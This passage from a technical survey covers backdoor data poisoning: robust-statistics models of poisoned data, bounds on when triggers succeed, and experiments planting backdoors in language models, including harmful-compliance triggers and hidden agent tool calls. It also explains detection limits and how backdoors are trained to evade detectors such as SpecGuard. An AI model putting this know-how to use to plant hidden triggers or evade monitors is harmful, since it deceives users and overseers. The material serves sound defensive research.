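The poisoned mixture is a case of a model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, with P = P_0, Q = P_b and ε = γ. In Huber's model, the data come from (1−ε)P + εQ, where P is the true distribution and an adversary chooses Q. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that among N data points, the number of corrupted points in this model has a mean of εN but no upper limit.

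Robust statistics usually studies how well we can estimate some property of P, such as its mean, when Q can be any distribution. A backdoor attacker, however, has to choose a Q that barely changes the model's performance on P.

*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) compares Huber's adversary with two stronger ones. Huber's adversary must choose the corrupted points independently of each other. An oblivious adversary can coordinate them but must commit to a plan before seeing the sample. An adaptive adversary sees the sample first and can then alter a fraction ε of it arbitrarily. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that the adaptive adversary can also remove clean points, whereas Huber's can only add bad ones.

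The power to remove points matters for the one-class attacks above. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) observes that an adversary who may shift the distribution by a total variation distance of ε is strictly stronger than Huber's. Replacing class-1 examples worth 5% of the training set shifts the distribution by at most 0.05. To write the result in Huber's form, with P_0 intact, we need ε = 0.10, twice the fraction of data replaced, and a Q that is half triggered examples and half ordinary members of class 0.

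Real attackers may also deliberately choose which examples to poison. Wang and colleagues cite attacks that poison the examples with the most influence on the decision boundary, or those nearest to it. If the chance of being chosen depends only on the example itself, the training examples remain independent draws from a single distribution, although its clean part is no longer P_0. If the attacker ranks the whole collection and poisons the top 50, whether each example is poisoned depends on all the others, so the draws are no longer independent.

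*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) shows that Huber's model is equivalent to a variant in which the adversary sees the clean sample before adding points. This suggests that assuming independence is less restrictive than it seems. But the equivalence concerns only which statistical tasks are solvable, and it allows the solver a polynomially larger sample, so it does not imply that 50 random poisoned examples do as much damage as 50 hand-picked ones.

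### The mixture met after deployment

The poisoning rate γ describes the training set and does not determine how many triggered inputs the model will receive after deployment. If a share r of the inputs after deployment carry the trigger, the full set of inputs is also a mixture, with r in place of γ. For example, an attacker might poison 5% of a training set of traffic signs and later put the trigger, a yellow square, on only one stop sign.

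For detecting triggered inputs, Pichler and colleagues give the test input its own probability of being triggered, separate from γ. They specify in a footnote that a triggered test input follows P_b, not P_1. Most draws from P_1 would be clean.

The labels differ too. In the training data, a stop sign with a yellow square has the label "speed limit", but on the road it is still a stop sign. An engineer who holds back part of a poisoned dataset for testing will count every successful attack as a correct answer. Testing on correctly labelled inputs from the deployment mixture is no better if r is tiny, because rare failures barely change overall accuracy. This is why Wang and colleagues and *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* measure performance on clean and triggered inputs separately.

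*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) treats the training set S and the test input x as separate parts of one joint input (S, x). It writes the prediction as A(S)(x), the result of running the learning algorithm A on S and applying the trained model to x. A backdoor attacker changes both parts, and the two changes need not match. Wang and colleagues mention an attack with asymmetric triggers, where the trigger used in training differs from the one used at test time. A threat model for such an attack needs two trigger distributions.

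## When does the mixture model predict that an attack will succeed?

In the Gaussian example, the attack succeeded with a trigger of length 4 and failed with one of length 1. Two lines of theory extend this kind of prediction to other data and other learners. Wang and colleagues bound the errors of a model trained on the poisoned mixture. Manoj and Blum ask whether the set of functions available to the learner is flexible enough to include a backdoored one.

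### Matching the clean model

Wang and colleagues define success by comparison with an honestly trained model. A learner trains on n examples and produces f̂, an estimate of the probability that an input has label 1. The attacker's target label is 0. Three risks measure how far f̂ is from the right answer, averaged over inputs and training sets:

- R_clean compares f̂ with the clean probability f_0 on clean inputs.
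- R_trig compares f̂ with 0 on triggered inputs.
- R_poi compares f̂ with the poisoned probability f_1 on inputs from the poisoned mixture.

The attack succeeds if, as n grows, R_clean and R_trig both stay within a constant factor of the clean risk of a model trained on untampered data (the honest model). The constant can be any fixed number, so an attack still succeeds if the backdoored model has ten times the honest model's error at every n. But the honest model's risk usually tends to zero, so an attack whose R_trig stays at 1% eventually counts as a failure, even though that would be low enough for most attackers.

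### Bounds on the two risks

The upper bounds require three assumptions. The density of each class must fall with distance from the class mean in every direction, at least far from the mean, as it does for a normal distribution. The loss must change smoothly with the prediction, a condition that the absolute difference meets. If m_0 and m_1 are the class means, the trigger η must satisfy ‖η‖ ≥ 4·cos(η, m_1 − m_0)·‖m_1 − m_0‖. A trigger at right angles to the line between the means meets this condition at any length, while one that points straight from the mean of class 0 to the mean of class 1 must be at least four times as long as the distance between the means.

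Let H be the probability that an input lies at least ‖η‖/4 from its class mean, measured along the direction of the trigger. If the two classes give different values, H is the larger. For the absolute difference, the bounds are

R_clean ≤ (R_poi + H)/(1−γ)

R_trig ≤ (R_poi + H)/γ

For other losses, H also acquires an exponent and a constant factor.

H comes from considering a hyperplane perpendicular to the trigger that separates most clean data from most triggered data. At most a share H of each lies on the wrong side, so misplaced points make up at most γH + (1−γ)H = H of the mixture. In the worst case, all the resulting error falls on triggered inputs, which make up a share γ of the mixture, so their average error is at most H/γ.

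The lower bounds use g, the smallest density of class 1 near the point m_1 − η, one trigger length from the class mean. With positive constants C_1 and C_2 that depend on the clean distribution,

R_clean ≥ γC_1g − C_2R_poi

R_trig ≥ (1−γ)C_1g − C_2R_poi

For many standard algorithms, R_poi tends to zero as the training set grows, but H and g stay fixed because they depend only on the trigger and the clean distribution. With plenty of data, whether the attack succeeds therefore depends on how much clean data lies a trigger's length away from the class means.

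The upper bounds are loose. In the Gaussian example with η = 4 and γ = 0.05, H is 0.32, and the bound on R_trig is 6.3 even for a learner that finds f_1 exactly. No risk can exceed 1, and the true value is about 0.06. The bound falls below 0.1 only when the trigger is longer than 11. So the theorem is more useful for comparing triggers than for predicting a success rate.

The bounds also become less informative as γ shrinks. The upper limit on R_trig is 1,000 times R_poi + H when γ = 0.001. Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed as the poisoning rate approaches zero, and conjecture that the answer depends on both the clean distribution and the learning algorithm.

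### Direction and length of the trigger

For a fixed trigger length, the best trigger direction is the one in which the clean density falls fastest. In one simulation, Wang and colleagues use normally distributed classes with variance 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically. Three units from the class mean, the density is 22% of its peak in the horizontal direction and 0.01% in the vertical. A vertical trigger of length 3 therefore puts the poisoned examples where almost no clean examples have conflicting labels. It also protects accuracy on clean inputs, because few poisoned examples are near the clean ones.

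For normally distributed classes and a fixed γ, Wang and colleagues prove that the attacker should use the direction of smallest variance. The attack then succeeds if ‖η‖² is at least c_2 ln n and fails if it is at most c_1 ln n, for two constants c_1 < c_2. The trigger has to get longer as n grows because the honest model improves with more data and the attack has to match that improvement. Going from a thousand training examples to a million requires a trigger only about 1.4 times as long.

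If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, H is zero for a trigger of any length in that direction. Suppose one pixel is black in every clean image. Brightening it slightly produces an image that never occurs in the clean data, so according to the theorem any brightness above zero is enough. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why triggers that people cannot see still work, since high-dimensional data such as images often lie close to a lower-dimensional surface.

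This result also assumes that the learner learns the poisoned distribution at the same rate as the clean one, up to a constant. This is a strong assumption for a tiny trigger, because the learned function must change from one label to the other over a very short distance, and steep functions generally take more data to learn. Under the assumption, this difficulty changes only the constant, which does not affect whether the attack counts as successful.

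Wang and colleagues also conclude that attacks succeed more with a larger trigger and less with a small poisoning rate. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* finds that these two factors interact in a model trained with squared loss. More poison can increase the alignment between the learned weights and the trigger direction when the trigger is weak, but can reduce it when the trigger is strong. A strong trigger needs less alignment to change the output, so lower alignment does not necessarily mean a less successful attack.

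### The benchmark tests

The simulation used 100 training examples, a poisoning rate of 20%, and triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles. Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs, and the error on triggered inputs was lowest for vertical triggers. These results agree with the theory. However, the vertical direction both has low variance and is perpendicular to the line between the class means, so the simulation does not separate the effect of low variance from the effect of avoiding the other class.

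Wang and colleagues then added BadNets-style square patches to images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. They poisoned 5% of the data and used the patch's pixel value, from 0 to 255, as the size of the trigger. These are the results for ResNet, a standard image network.

| Pixel value of the patch | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success |
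|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

Attack success rises with the pixel value, as the theory predicts, but the MNIST column also shows the limits of the subspace result. The corners of MNIST images are almost always black, so a patch of value 1 lies outside the clean data and should work. However, it succeeded on only 72% of images, and clean accuracy fell to 82%. The best possible predictor would have kept its clean accuracy, because 5% of examples with the target label are too few to outweigh correctly labelled ones. The loss must therefore come from the network's training, which the theorem covers only by assumption.

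The CIFAR-10 columns are harder to interpret because the patch replaces the original pixels. A patch of value 1 is nearly black, so it greatly changes a photograph with a bright corner. The patch's pixel value measures the size of the change only if the corner was already black.

In another CIFAR-10 test, Wang and colleagues compared how much four attacks change each dimension of the data, relative to that dimension's standard deviation. Three recent attacks, including WaNet, made larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions than BadNets did. This is weak evidence that these attacks exploit those dimensions, because dividing by a small standard deviation makes any change look large.

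The subspace result also has a version for generative models, in which an output distribution replaces the label. Wang and colleagues tested it on a translation model with a trigger word. The attack success rate was above 96%, and a standard translation quality score fell by 0.3%.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum define success in terms of the learner instead of densities. The learner has a fixed set of functions 𝓗, for example all linear classifiers, and picks one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Some function h* in 𝓗 labels every clean input correctly. The attacker adds triggered non-target examples with the target label, using only triggers that preserve the true label. The attack succeeds if some function in 𝓗 fits all the clean and poisoned examples without error, and if, with probability at least 1−δ, the learner picks a function that assigns the target label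 to at least a fraction 1−ε of triggered non-target inputs. This must hold for any number of clean examples.

The memorization capacity is the largest k for which the learner can memorize k non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs. The learner can memorize these sets if, for every way of assigning one of the two labels to each set, 𝓗 contains a function that gives all inputs in each set the assigned label and still agrees with h* on clean inputs with probability 1. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) describes the capacity as the extent to which a learner can memorize irrelevant data from outside the clean distribution with arbitrary labels.

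For a backdoor, only sets that the attacker can reach matter. We get such a set by applying one permitted trigger function to all the non-target inputs. Manoj and Blum prove two theorems about the capacity for these sets:

- If the capacity is zero, no attack can succeed in their sense.
- If it is at least one, an attack exists, and it needs a number of poisoned examples of the order of (VC + ln(1/δ))/ε.

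VC is the VC dimension of 𝓗, the largest number of points that functions in 𝓗 can label in every possible way. It is never smaller than the memorization capacity.

In outline, the first theorem holds because a successful attack would itself be memorization. The backdoored function gives the triggered set the target label, h* gives it the true label, and the two agree on clean data. Functions in 𝓗 can therefore label that set either way, so the capacity is at least one. In the second theorem, some function fits all the training data, so the learner will find one that does. By a standard result of learning theory, a function that fits enough random triggered examples also gives the attacker's label to most new ones.

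Zero capacity does not rule out every harmful attack, because the definition requires a perfect fit to the training data and a backdoored function that almost never disagrees with h* on clean inputs. The theorem does not cover even the strong trigger in the Gaussian example, which works on most inputs but not all.

Capacity can also be positive when clean data fill the whole input space. Manoj and Blum consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and functions that switch label at most d times. If h* switches s times, the capacity is at least (d−s)/2, rounded down, because two spare switches can give the wrong label to a single point, which has probability zero. If h* switches once and the learner's functions can switch up to five times, the learner can memorize at least two such points.

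### A plane in three dimensions

Suppose each input has three coordinates, but the third is zero in all clean data, so the data lie in a plane. The first coordinate is between 1 and 3 for positive examples and between −3 and −1 for negative ones, and the second can be anything from −3 to 3. A linear classifier computes the score w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 and labels the input positive if the score is above zero. With the weights w = (1, 0, 0), it labels every clean input correctly.

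The attacker wants negative inputs to be classified as positive and uses the trigger η = (0, 0, 0.1). The trigger doesn't change the true label, which depends only on the first coordinate. Suppose the classifier has weights w = (1, 0, 40). On clean data the third coordinate is zero, so every score is the same as before. On triggered inputs the score rises by 40 × 0.1 = 4, so a negative input that scored between −3 and −1 now scores between 1 and 3. The classifier therefore labels every triggered input positive and every clean input correctly.

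The clean data do not constrain w_3, and the attacker exploits this. The classifier gives the triggered set its true label when w_3 is 0 and the attacker's label when w_3 is 40, so the memorization capacity is at least one. In general, for linear classifiers in d dimensions, if the data span only s dimensions, the capacity for additive triggers is at least d − s.

If the third coordinate varied between −1 and 1 in the clean data, the weight of 40 would make the classifier mislabel clean inputs. For example, a clean negative input at (−1, 0, 0.1) would score −1 + 4 = 3 and be classified as positive. Manoj and Blum prove that the capacity of linear classifiers is zero when the data fill a convex region, except for the boundary between the classes.

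The attacker does not need to know which directions are unused. Manoj and Blum show that a random direction works with high probability if d is large enough compared with s and the classes are far enough apart. On average, a random direction in 10,000 dimensions has only 0.1% of its squared length inside a given 10-dimensional subspace, so it is almost at right angles to the data.

### A learner with limited weights

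The attack in the plane needed a weight of 40 because the trigger was short. Manoj and Blum use this link between trigger length and weight to describe a learner that cannot fit the poisoned set. Let M be the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves on the clean data, where the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The attacker may move inputs by at most M. The learner considers only weight vectors of length at most 1/M, and counts an example as wrong unless its score is at least 1 on the correct side.

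A clean negative input must then score −1 or lower, and its triggered copy, labeled "positive", must score 1 or higher. The score has to rise by at least 2 over a distance of at most M, but a weight vector of length 1/M can raise it by at most 1. In the plane, M is 1, so w_3 cannot exceed 1, but fitting both points would require a w_3 of at least 20.

Manoj and Blum prove that with enough clean and poisoned examples, every permitted weight vector makes at least one error on the training set. A learner who knows M and expects a perfect fit can take the errors as a sign that the data may be poisoned. The result does not identify the poisoned examples, and few people know the margin of their clean data in advance.

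### Bounds for clean-label attacks

Both theories above concern attackers who change labels. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds for attackers who add the trigger to a fraction α of the target class and leave the labels correct. These bounds hold for any network of a given width and depth, regardless of the training algorithm, and do not require densities that decrease with distance from a class mean.

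The first bound limits the error on clean inputs to (4−2α)/(1−α) times the error on the poisoned training set, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. At α = 0.05 the factor is 4.1, and at α = 0.5 it is 6.

The second bound concerns triggered inputs. It is harder to prove because the poisoned training set contains no triggered examples from other classes, so a network can fit it perfectly without learning to mislabel them. Yu and colleagues therefore add three conditions:

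1. The trigger stops a network trained on clean data from recognising the target class.
2. The trigger looks similar on inputs from different classes.
3. The trigger on its own has nearly the same effect on the target-class output as the trigger added to an image, once we subtract the clean network's output.

The error on triggered inputs is then at most a multiple of the training loss divided by α, plus terms that are small when the conditions hold closely and there is plenty of data. The loss is divided by α because the average loss over the whole training set can be low even when the loss on a few poisoned examples is high.

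The first condition explains why clean-label attackers benefit from spoiling the image's original features. If the network can't identify a cat by its usual features, it has to rely on the trigger to fit the label "cat". The third condition involves the victim's trained network, so the attacker cannot check it in advance.

The bounds' numerical values are of little use for real networks. With ten classes, 50,000 examples, and a network 500 units wide and 18 layers deep, one term in the first bound is about 127, not counting its unspecified constant, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

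### The number of poisons and their share

Manoj and Blum's bound is on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training set. In the plane, where the VC dimension is 3, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the attacker needs about 600 poisoned examples, up to a constant factor, whether the learner has a thousand clean examples or a billion.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. The training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack was meant to make the model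 write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

Souly and colleagues added the trigger to a prompt and measured the rise in perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is. They counted a rise above 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

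Larger models had more clean data to dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn, so the two effects might have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the data help separate these effects because they vary the amount of clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. The attack worked about equally well in all of these runs.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples used in training up to that point. When poisoned examples were packed densely into the same training steps, the attack needed more of them. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Neither effect can appear in Manoj and Blum's theory, because the learner receives all the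 data at once and their order is irrelevant.

The third experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when they contained the trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But the added data were harmless requests, and the number of harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse, always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when the clean examples most similar to the poisoned ones greatly outnumber them.

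These results support the prediction that clean data hardly matter when they never contain the trigger, but they do not support the rest of the formula. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, so the bound for a model with 13 billion parameters is in the billions and more than 20 times the bound for the smallest model. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for each. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a sufficient number, but it shows that the VC dimension is a poor guide to how many poisons a large network needs. The bounds of Wang and colleagues are no more informative here, because dividing by a poisoning rate of 0.00016% multiplies every term by more than 600,000. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) develops a mathematical model specifically for poisoned pre-training.

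The required number of poisoned examples varies between backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B, in which the backdoor made an AI agent issue a hidden tool call. The researchers counted a backdoor as installed if the attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached this level, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no consistent relation to the poisoned share of the data. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a narrower test than those of Souly and colleagues.

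The share of poisoned examples still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. According to *SilentCall*, clean examples keep the behaviour conditional on the trigger, and a model trained on more poisoned than clean examples is easy to catch. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that a high poisoning rate damages performance on clean inputs.

More complex triggers also need more examples. In Kaneko's experiments, where the trigger condition requires all of k chosen strings to be present, some runs with k = 9 did not reach the required accuracy with 10,000 training examples, and most runs with k = 10 did not. Manoj and Blum's bound cannot reflect this difference, because for a given network the VC dimension is the same whether the trigger is one string or ten.

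## What can a defender detect if the backdoor is a mixture?

An attack that succeeds under the mixture model may still be easy to detect. Pichler and colleagues treat detection as a hypothesis test, in which the defender decides whether the training data came from the clean distribution P_0 or the poisoned mixture P_1.

### A hidden coin

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin J that the defender cannot see. If J = 0, the N training examples are independent draws from P_0, and if J = 1, they are independent draws from P_1. The training algorithm turns them into parameters θ. The defender receives θ, along with M extra clean examples that the attacker cannot access, and applies a detector g that outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". (Pichler and colleagues swap the two outputs once in their prose, but their proofs use this convention.) The detector's error is

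Pr[ g ≠ J ] = ½·Pr[ g = 1, given J = 0 ] + ½·Pr[ g = 0, given J = 1 ]

A detector's error is the average of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate. A detector that always outputs "clean" has an error of ½, and so does one that guesses at random.

Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all defence papers test only backdoored models and so never report false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows why defences should be tested on clean models too. Its detector flagged every backdoored model in the paper but also two of the six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The false alarms disappeared once the researchers rescaled each model's weight changes.

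The defender only has to guess J. Reconstructing the trigger condition is a different task, as Kaneko points out.

### Total variation distance

How well anyone can guess J depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest gap between their probabilities for the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over all events A of | P(A) − Q(A) |

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same example. (For infinitely many events, the maximum becomes a least upper bound.)

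In the four-pixel example, the attacker paints the fourth pixel white and changes the label to "bright". Let A be the event that an example has a white fourth pixel and the label "bright". Every triggered example is in A, but only 4 of the 16 clean examples are, so P_b(A) = 1 and P_0(A) = 1/4. No other event has a larger gap between its probabilities under P_b and P_0, so TV(P_0, P_b) = 3/4.

Mixing in clean data reduces the distance in proportion to the poisoning rate:

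TV(P_0, P_1) = γ·TV(P_0, P_b)

For γ = 0.05, the total variation (TV) distance is 0.0375. A defender who sees one training example and guesses optimally which of two equally likely distributions produced it is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV). Here that is about 0.48, barely better than chance.

### The best error when both distributions are known

With N examples, the best error is ½(1 − TV(P_0^N, P_1^N)), where P^N is the distribution of N independent draws from P. The defender achieves it by answering "backdoored" whenever the data are at least as probable under P_1 as under P_0. Because N draws increase the distance at most N-fold, every detector satisfies

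error ≥ ½ − (γN/2)·TV(P_0, P_b)

Suppose that γ = 0.01, N = 50, and clean and triggered examples never coincide, so TV(P_0, P_b) = 1. The lower bound on the error is ½ − 0.25 = 0.25. The best detector answers "backdoored" if it finds at least one triggered example. It never raises a false alarm, but it misses the backdoor when all 50 examples are clean, which has probability 0.99^50, or about 0.605. Its error is half of that, about 0.30.

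With 500 examples, the exact error falls to about 0.003, while the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The product γN is the average number of poisoned examples, and the bound is positive only if γN·TV(P_0, P_b) is less than 1. For a defender who knows P_b, this bound does not rule out detecting an attack with hundreds of poisoned examples, but defenders don't usually know P_b.

### Four kinds of detector

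Pichler and colleagues compare detectors that receive increasing amounts of information.

| Type | Information available to the detector |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and M clean examples |
| 1 | The training data and M clean examples |
| 2 | The training data and the clean distribution P_0 |
| 3 | The training data, P_0 and the trigger distribution P_b |

Someone who has only a downloaded model is limited to Type 0 detectors. The other types are useful because a defender who can run one can also run the type before it. A defender with the training data can train a model on it and apply a Type 0 detector to the result. A defender who knows P_0 can draw M clean examples and run a Type 1 detector, and one who also knows P_b can ignore it and run a Type 2 detector.

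A detector with more information can imitate one with less and have the same error, so extra information never raises the lowest achievable error. If no Type 2 detector can do a task, no Type 0 or Type 1 detector can either. The argument requires the model to be the output of training on the data, so it fails if the attacker edits the weights afterwards.

### Why universal detection is impossible

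A universal detector would have a low error for every permitted pair (P_0, P_b), without information about which attack was used. If P_b could be arbitrarily close to P_0, even a Type 3 detector would fail. Pichler and colleagues therefore allow only pairs with TV(P_0, P_b) ≥ 1 − β. With β = 0.001, clean and triggered examples are almost completely separate, which should make detection easy.

The impossibility theorem applies when the alphabet, the set of all possible labelled examples, is infinite and β is positive. In that case, no Type 2 detector can guarantee an error below ½, however large the fixed number N of training examples is.

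The proof constructs an attack that the detector cannot recognise. Let P_0 be uniform over an alphabet of K examples. The attacker secretly picks a random list of m ≤ βK of these examples and draws the poisoned examples from P_b, the uniform distribution over the list. The distance between P_0 and P_b is then at least 1 − β, because the list covers at most a fraction β of the alphabet.

The defender knows P_0 but not the list. Each poisoned example, on its own, is a random member of the alphabet, like a clean one. The attack can be detected only if the attacker draws the same list entry more than once, which would make repeats more common than in clean training data. If m is much larger than N², such repeats are unlikely, for the same reason that a small group of people probably has no shared birthday. The detector's error, averaged over all possible lists, is then close to ½, so at least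 one list gives an error close to ½. In an infinite alphabet, the attacker can make m as large as necessary.

This argument does not depend on the poisoning rate and holds even if every training example is poisoned. Extra clean examples do not help, because the defender already knows P_0 completely.

For a finite alphabet of size |𝒳|, the same construction gives a minimum training-set size for an error of at most α:

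N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √( ¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|𝒳| − 1)·ln(1/(2α)) )

Pichler and colleagues evaluate this for α = 0.1 and β = 0.001. An image's alphabet size is the number of possible pixel values raised to the power of the number of values in the image. The last three rows are for tabular datasets of census records, medical records and flower measurements.

| Dataset | Alphabet size | Training examples needed, at least |
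|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 256^150528 | 10^181252 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256^3072 | 10^3697 |
| MNIST | 256^784 | 10^942 |
| MNIST in black and white | 2^784 | 10^116 |
| Adult | 10^21.86 | 10^9 |
| Heart Disease | 10^13.51 | 10^5 |
| Iris | 10^6.35 | 10 |

Values in the last column are rounded down to a power of ten; for Iris, the formula gives about 59 before rounding. No one will ever have 10^3697 images, so universal detection is infeasible for CIFAR-10.

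### When universal detection is possible

For small alphabets, Pichler and colleagues describe a detector that works. It counts how often each possible example occurs in the training data and answers "backdoored" if these frequencies are at least γ(1−β)/2 from P_0 in total variation distance. Its error is at most α if

α > 2|𝒳|·exp( −2Nγ²(1−β)² / |𝒳|² )

The number of examples this condition requires grows slightly faster than |𝒳|², while the impossibility bound grows only as the square root of |𝒳|. For Iris, with γ = 0.05 and the same α and β as in the table, 59 examples are necessary and about 2 × 10^16 are sufficient. The two theorems therefore do not settle whether universal detection is practical for Iris, although they rule it out for images.

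Deciding whether a single input carries a trigger is no easier. If the alphabet is infinite and triggered inputs are rarer than clean inputs to clean models, no universal detector can guarantee a lower error than calling every input clean.

Pichler and colleagues also connect their problem to out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising data from a different distribution than the one a learner has seen. They call this task learnable for a set of distribution pairs if an algorithm trained only on clean data approaches the best possible error, at a rate that holds for every pair in the set. Here, each item to classify is a whole training set of N examples. They prove that the task is learnable exactly when, for every permitted pair, a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples can get arbitrarily close to the error of any Type 3 detector. In those cases, knowing the attack in advance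 gives the defender almost no advantage.

Whether this helps the defender depends on which pairs are permitted. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that OOD detection is not learnable in several settings, but notes that some of the conditions for these results may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which does not require a single rate for every case.

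Once the attacker has fixed a secret list, a large enough training set will contain noticeable repeats. In the impossibility theorem, however, the size of the training set is fixed first, and the attacker then chooses a longer list.

### Does the worst case matter?

Practical detectors catch many known attacks, which is consistent with the theorem because it only requires each detector to fail on some pair. The pair in the proof is also strange, because when P_0 is uniform over all labelled examples, every label is equally likely for every image and a classifier has nothing to learn. The definition of detection also doesn't require the attack to achieve either of the attacker's two goals, accuracy on clean inputs and the target label on triggered ones. A backdoor that achieves both has to change the model's behaviour, which might make it detectable.

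*SpecGuard* (2026) provides some evidence that making a backdoor harder to detect also makes it less effective. Its detector monitors how often the main model accepts text proposed by a small draft model, a setup called speculative decoding. The researchers trained backdoors to evade this detector. They measured detection by the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random triggered item above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a mild penalty for being detectable, the backdoor remained fully effective and the AUROC was 0.920. Stronger penalties pushed the AUROC towards 0.5, but the attack success rate fell to 23%, then 6%, and finally zero. The result covers only one detector and a few ways of evading it, so another attack might still be both stealthy and successful.

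Pichler and colleagues give an example of an effective attack that evades a particular detector. Two classes of points in the plane centre on (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The detector combines each point and its label into a single number by measuring along one fixed direction, then tests whether these numbers have the expected distribution. The attacker, who knows the direction, shifts the poisoned points and swaps their labels in a way that leaves the distribution unchanged. Poisoning half of the 150 examples moved the classifier's decision boundary, but the test did not detect the poisoning (p = 0.24). But the example depends on a very limited detector. A similar test along a direction at right angles to the first would have shown two groups about seven standard deviations apart.

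They conclude that detectors must assume something about the attacker or the data, and that designers should expect attackers to adapt to the detector. *SoK*, which surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences, lists missing tests against adaptive attackers among the field's main problems. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which inspects the small sets of weights added to fine-tune large models, assumes a non-adaptive attacker but says so openly.

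### Triggers as strong features

Khaddaj and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a hidden coin. Their hats on cats and tennis balls show that a trigger can look just like a natural feature of the data, so only an assumption can separate the two. They identify the assumptions behind existing defences and explain how each one can fail:

- Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal activations. An attacker who knows this can train on examples that do not.
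- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which is false for the hat.
- Another defence assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones. Clean-label examples can help, because their labels are correct.
- Some certified defences assume that features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy. Real datasets also contain useful features that are rare, so these defences can tolerate only a few poisoned examples without losing accuracy.

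Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is a yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears". Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k other training examples have it. The output here is the margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the label in the dataset. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

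s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k)

If p training examples carry the trigger, the assumption is that the trigger's strength at a fixed fraction of p, usually one half, exceeds that of every other feature with p examples by at least some δ > 0. The argument is that the trigger has no effect on the model when no training example carries it and controls the model's output when p examples do, so the output must rise steeply somewhere in between. But the rise need not happen at p/2.

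To estimate the strengths, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each example, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which other examples were in the training set. Triggered examples strongly support each other's labels, so the method looks for a group of examples with unusually high mutual influence. If the linear formulas are accurate enough relative to δ, the group of size p with the highest mutual influence is exactly the set of triggered examples. The defender doesn't know p, and finding this group is computationally hard, so the algorithm uses an approximate search over several group sizes, which the guarantee does not cover.

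In seven of eight experiments, the estimated strengths separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of at least 97%. In the eighth, with 5% of the data poisoned and relabelled, the AUROC was 60.9%. Half of the poisoned examples were enough to install the backdoor fully, so adding one more had no effect and the measured strength was almost zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 99.3%. A real defender could not have noticed the problem from the AUROC, because calculating it requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

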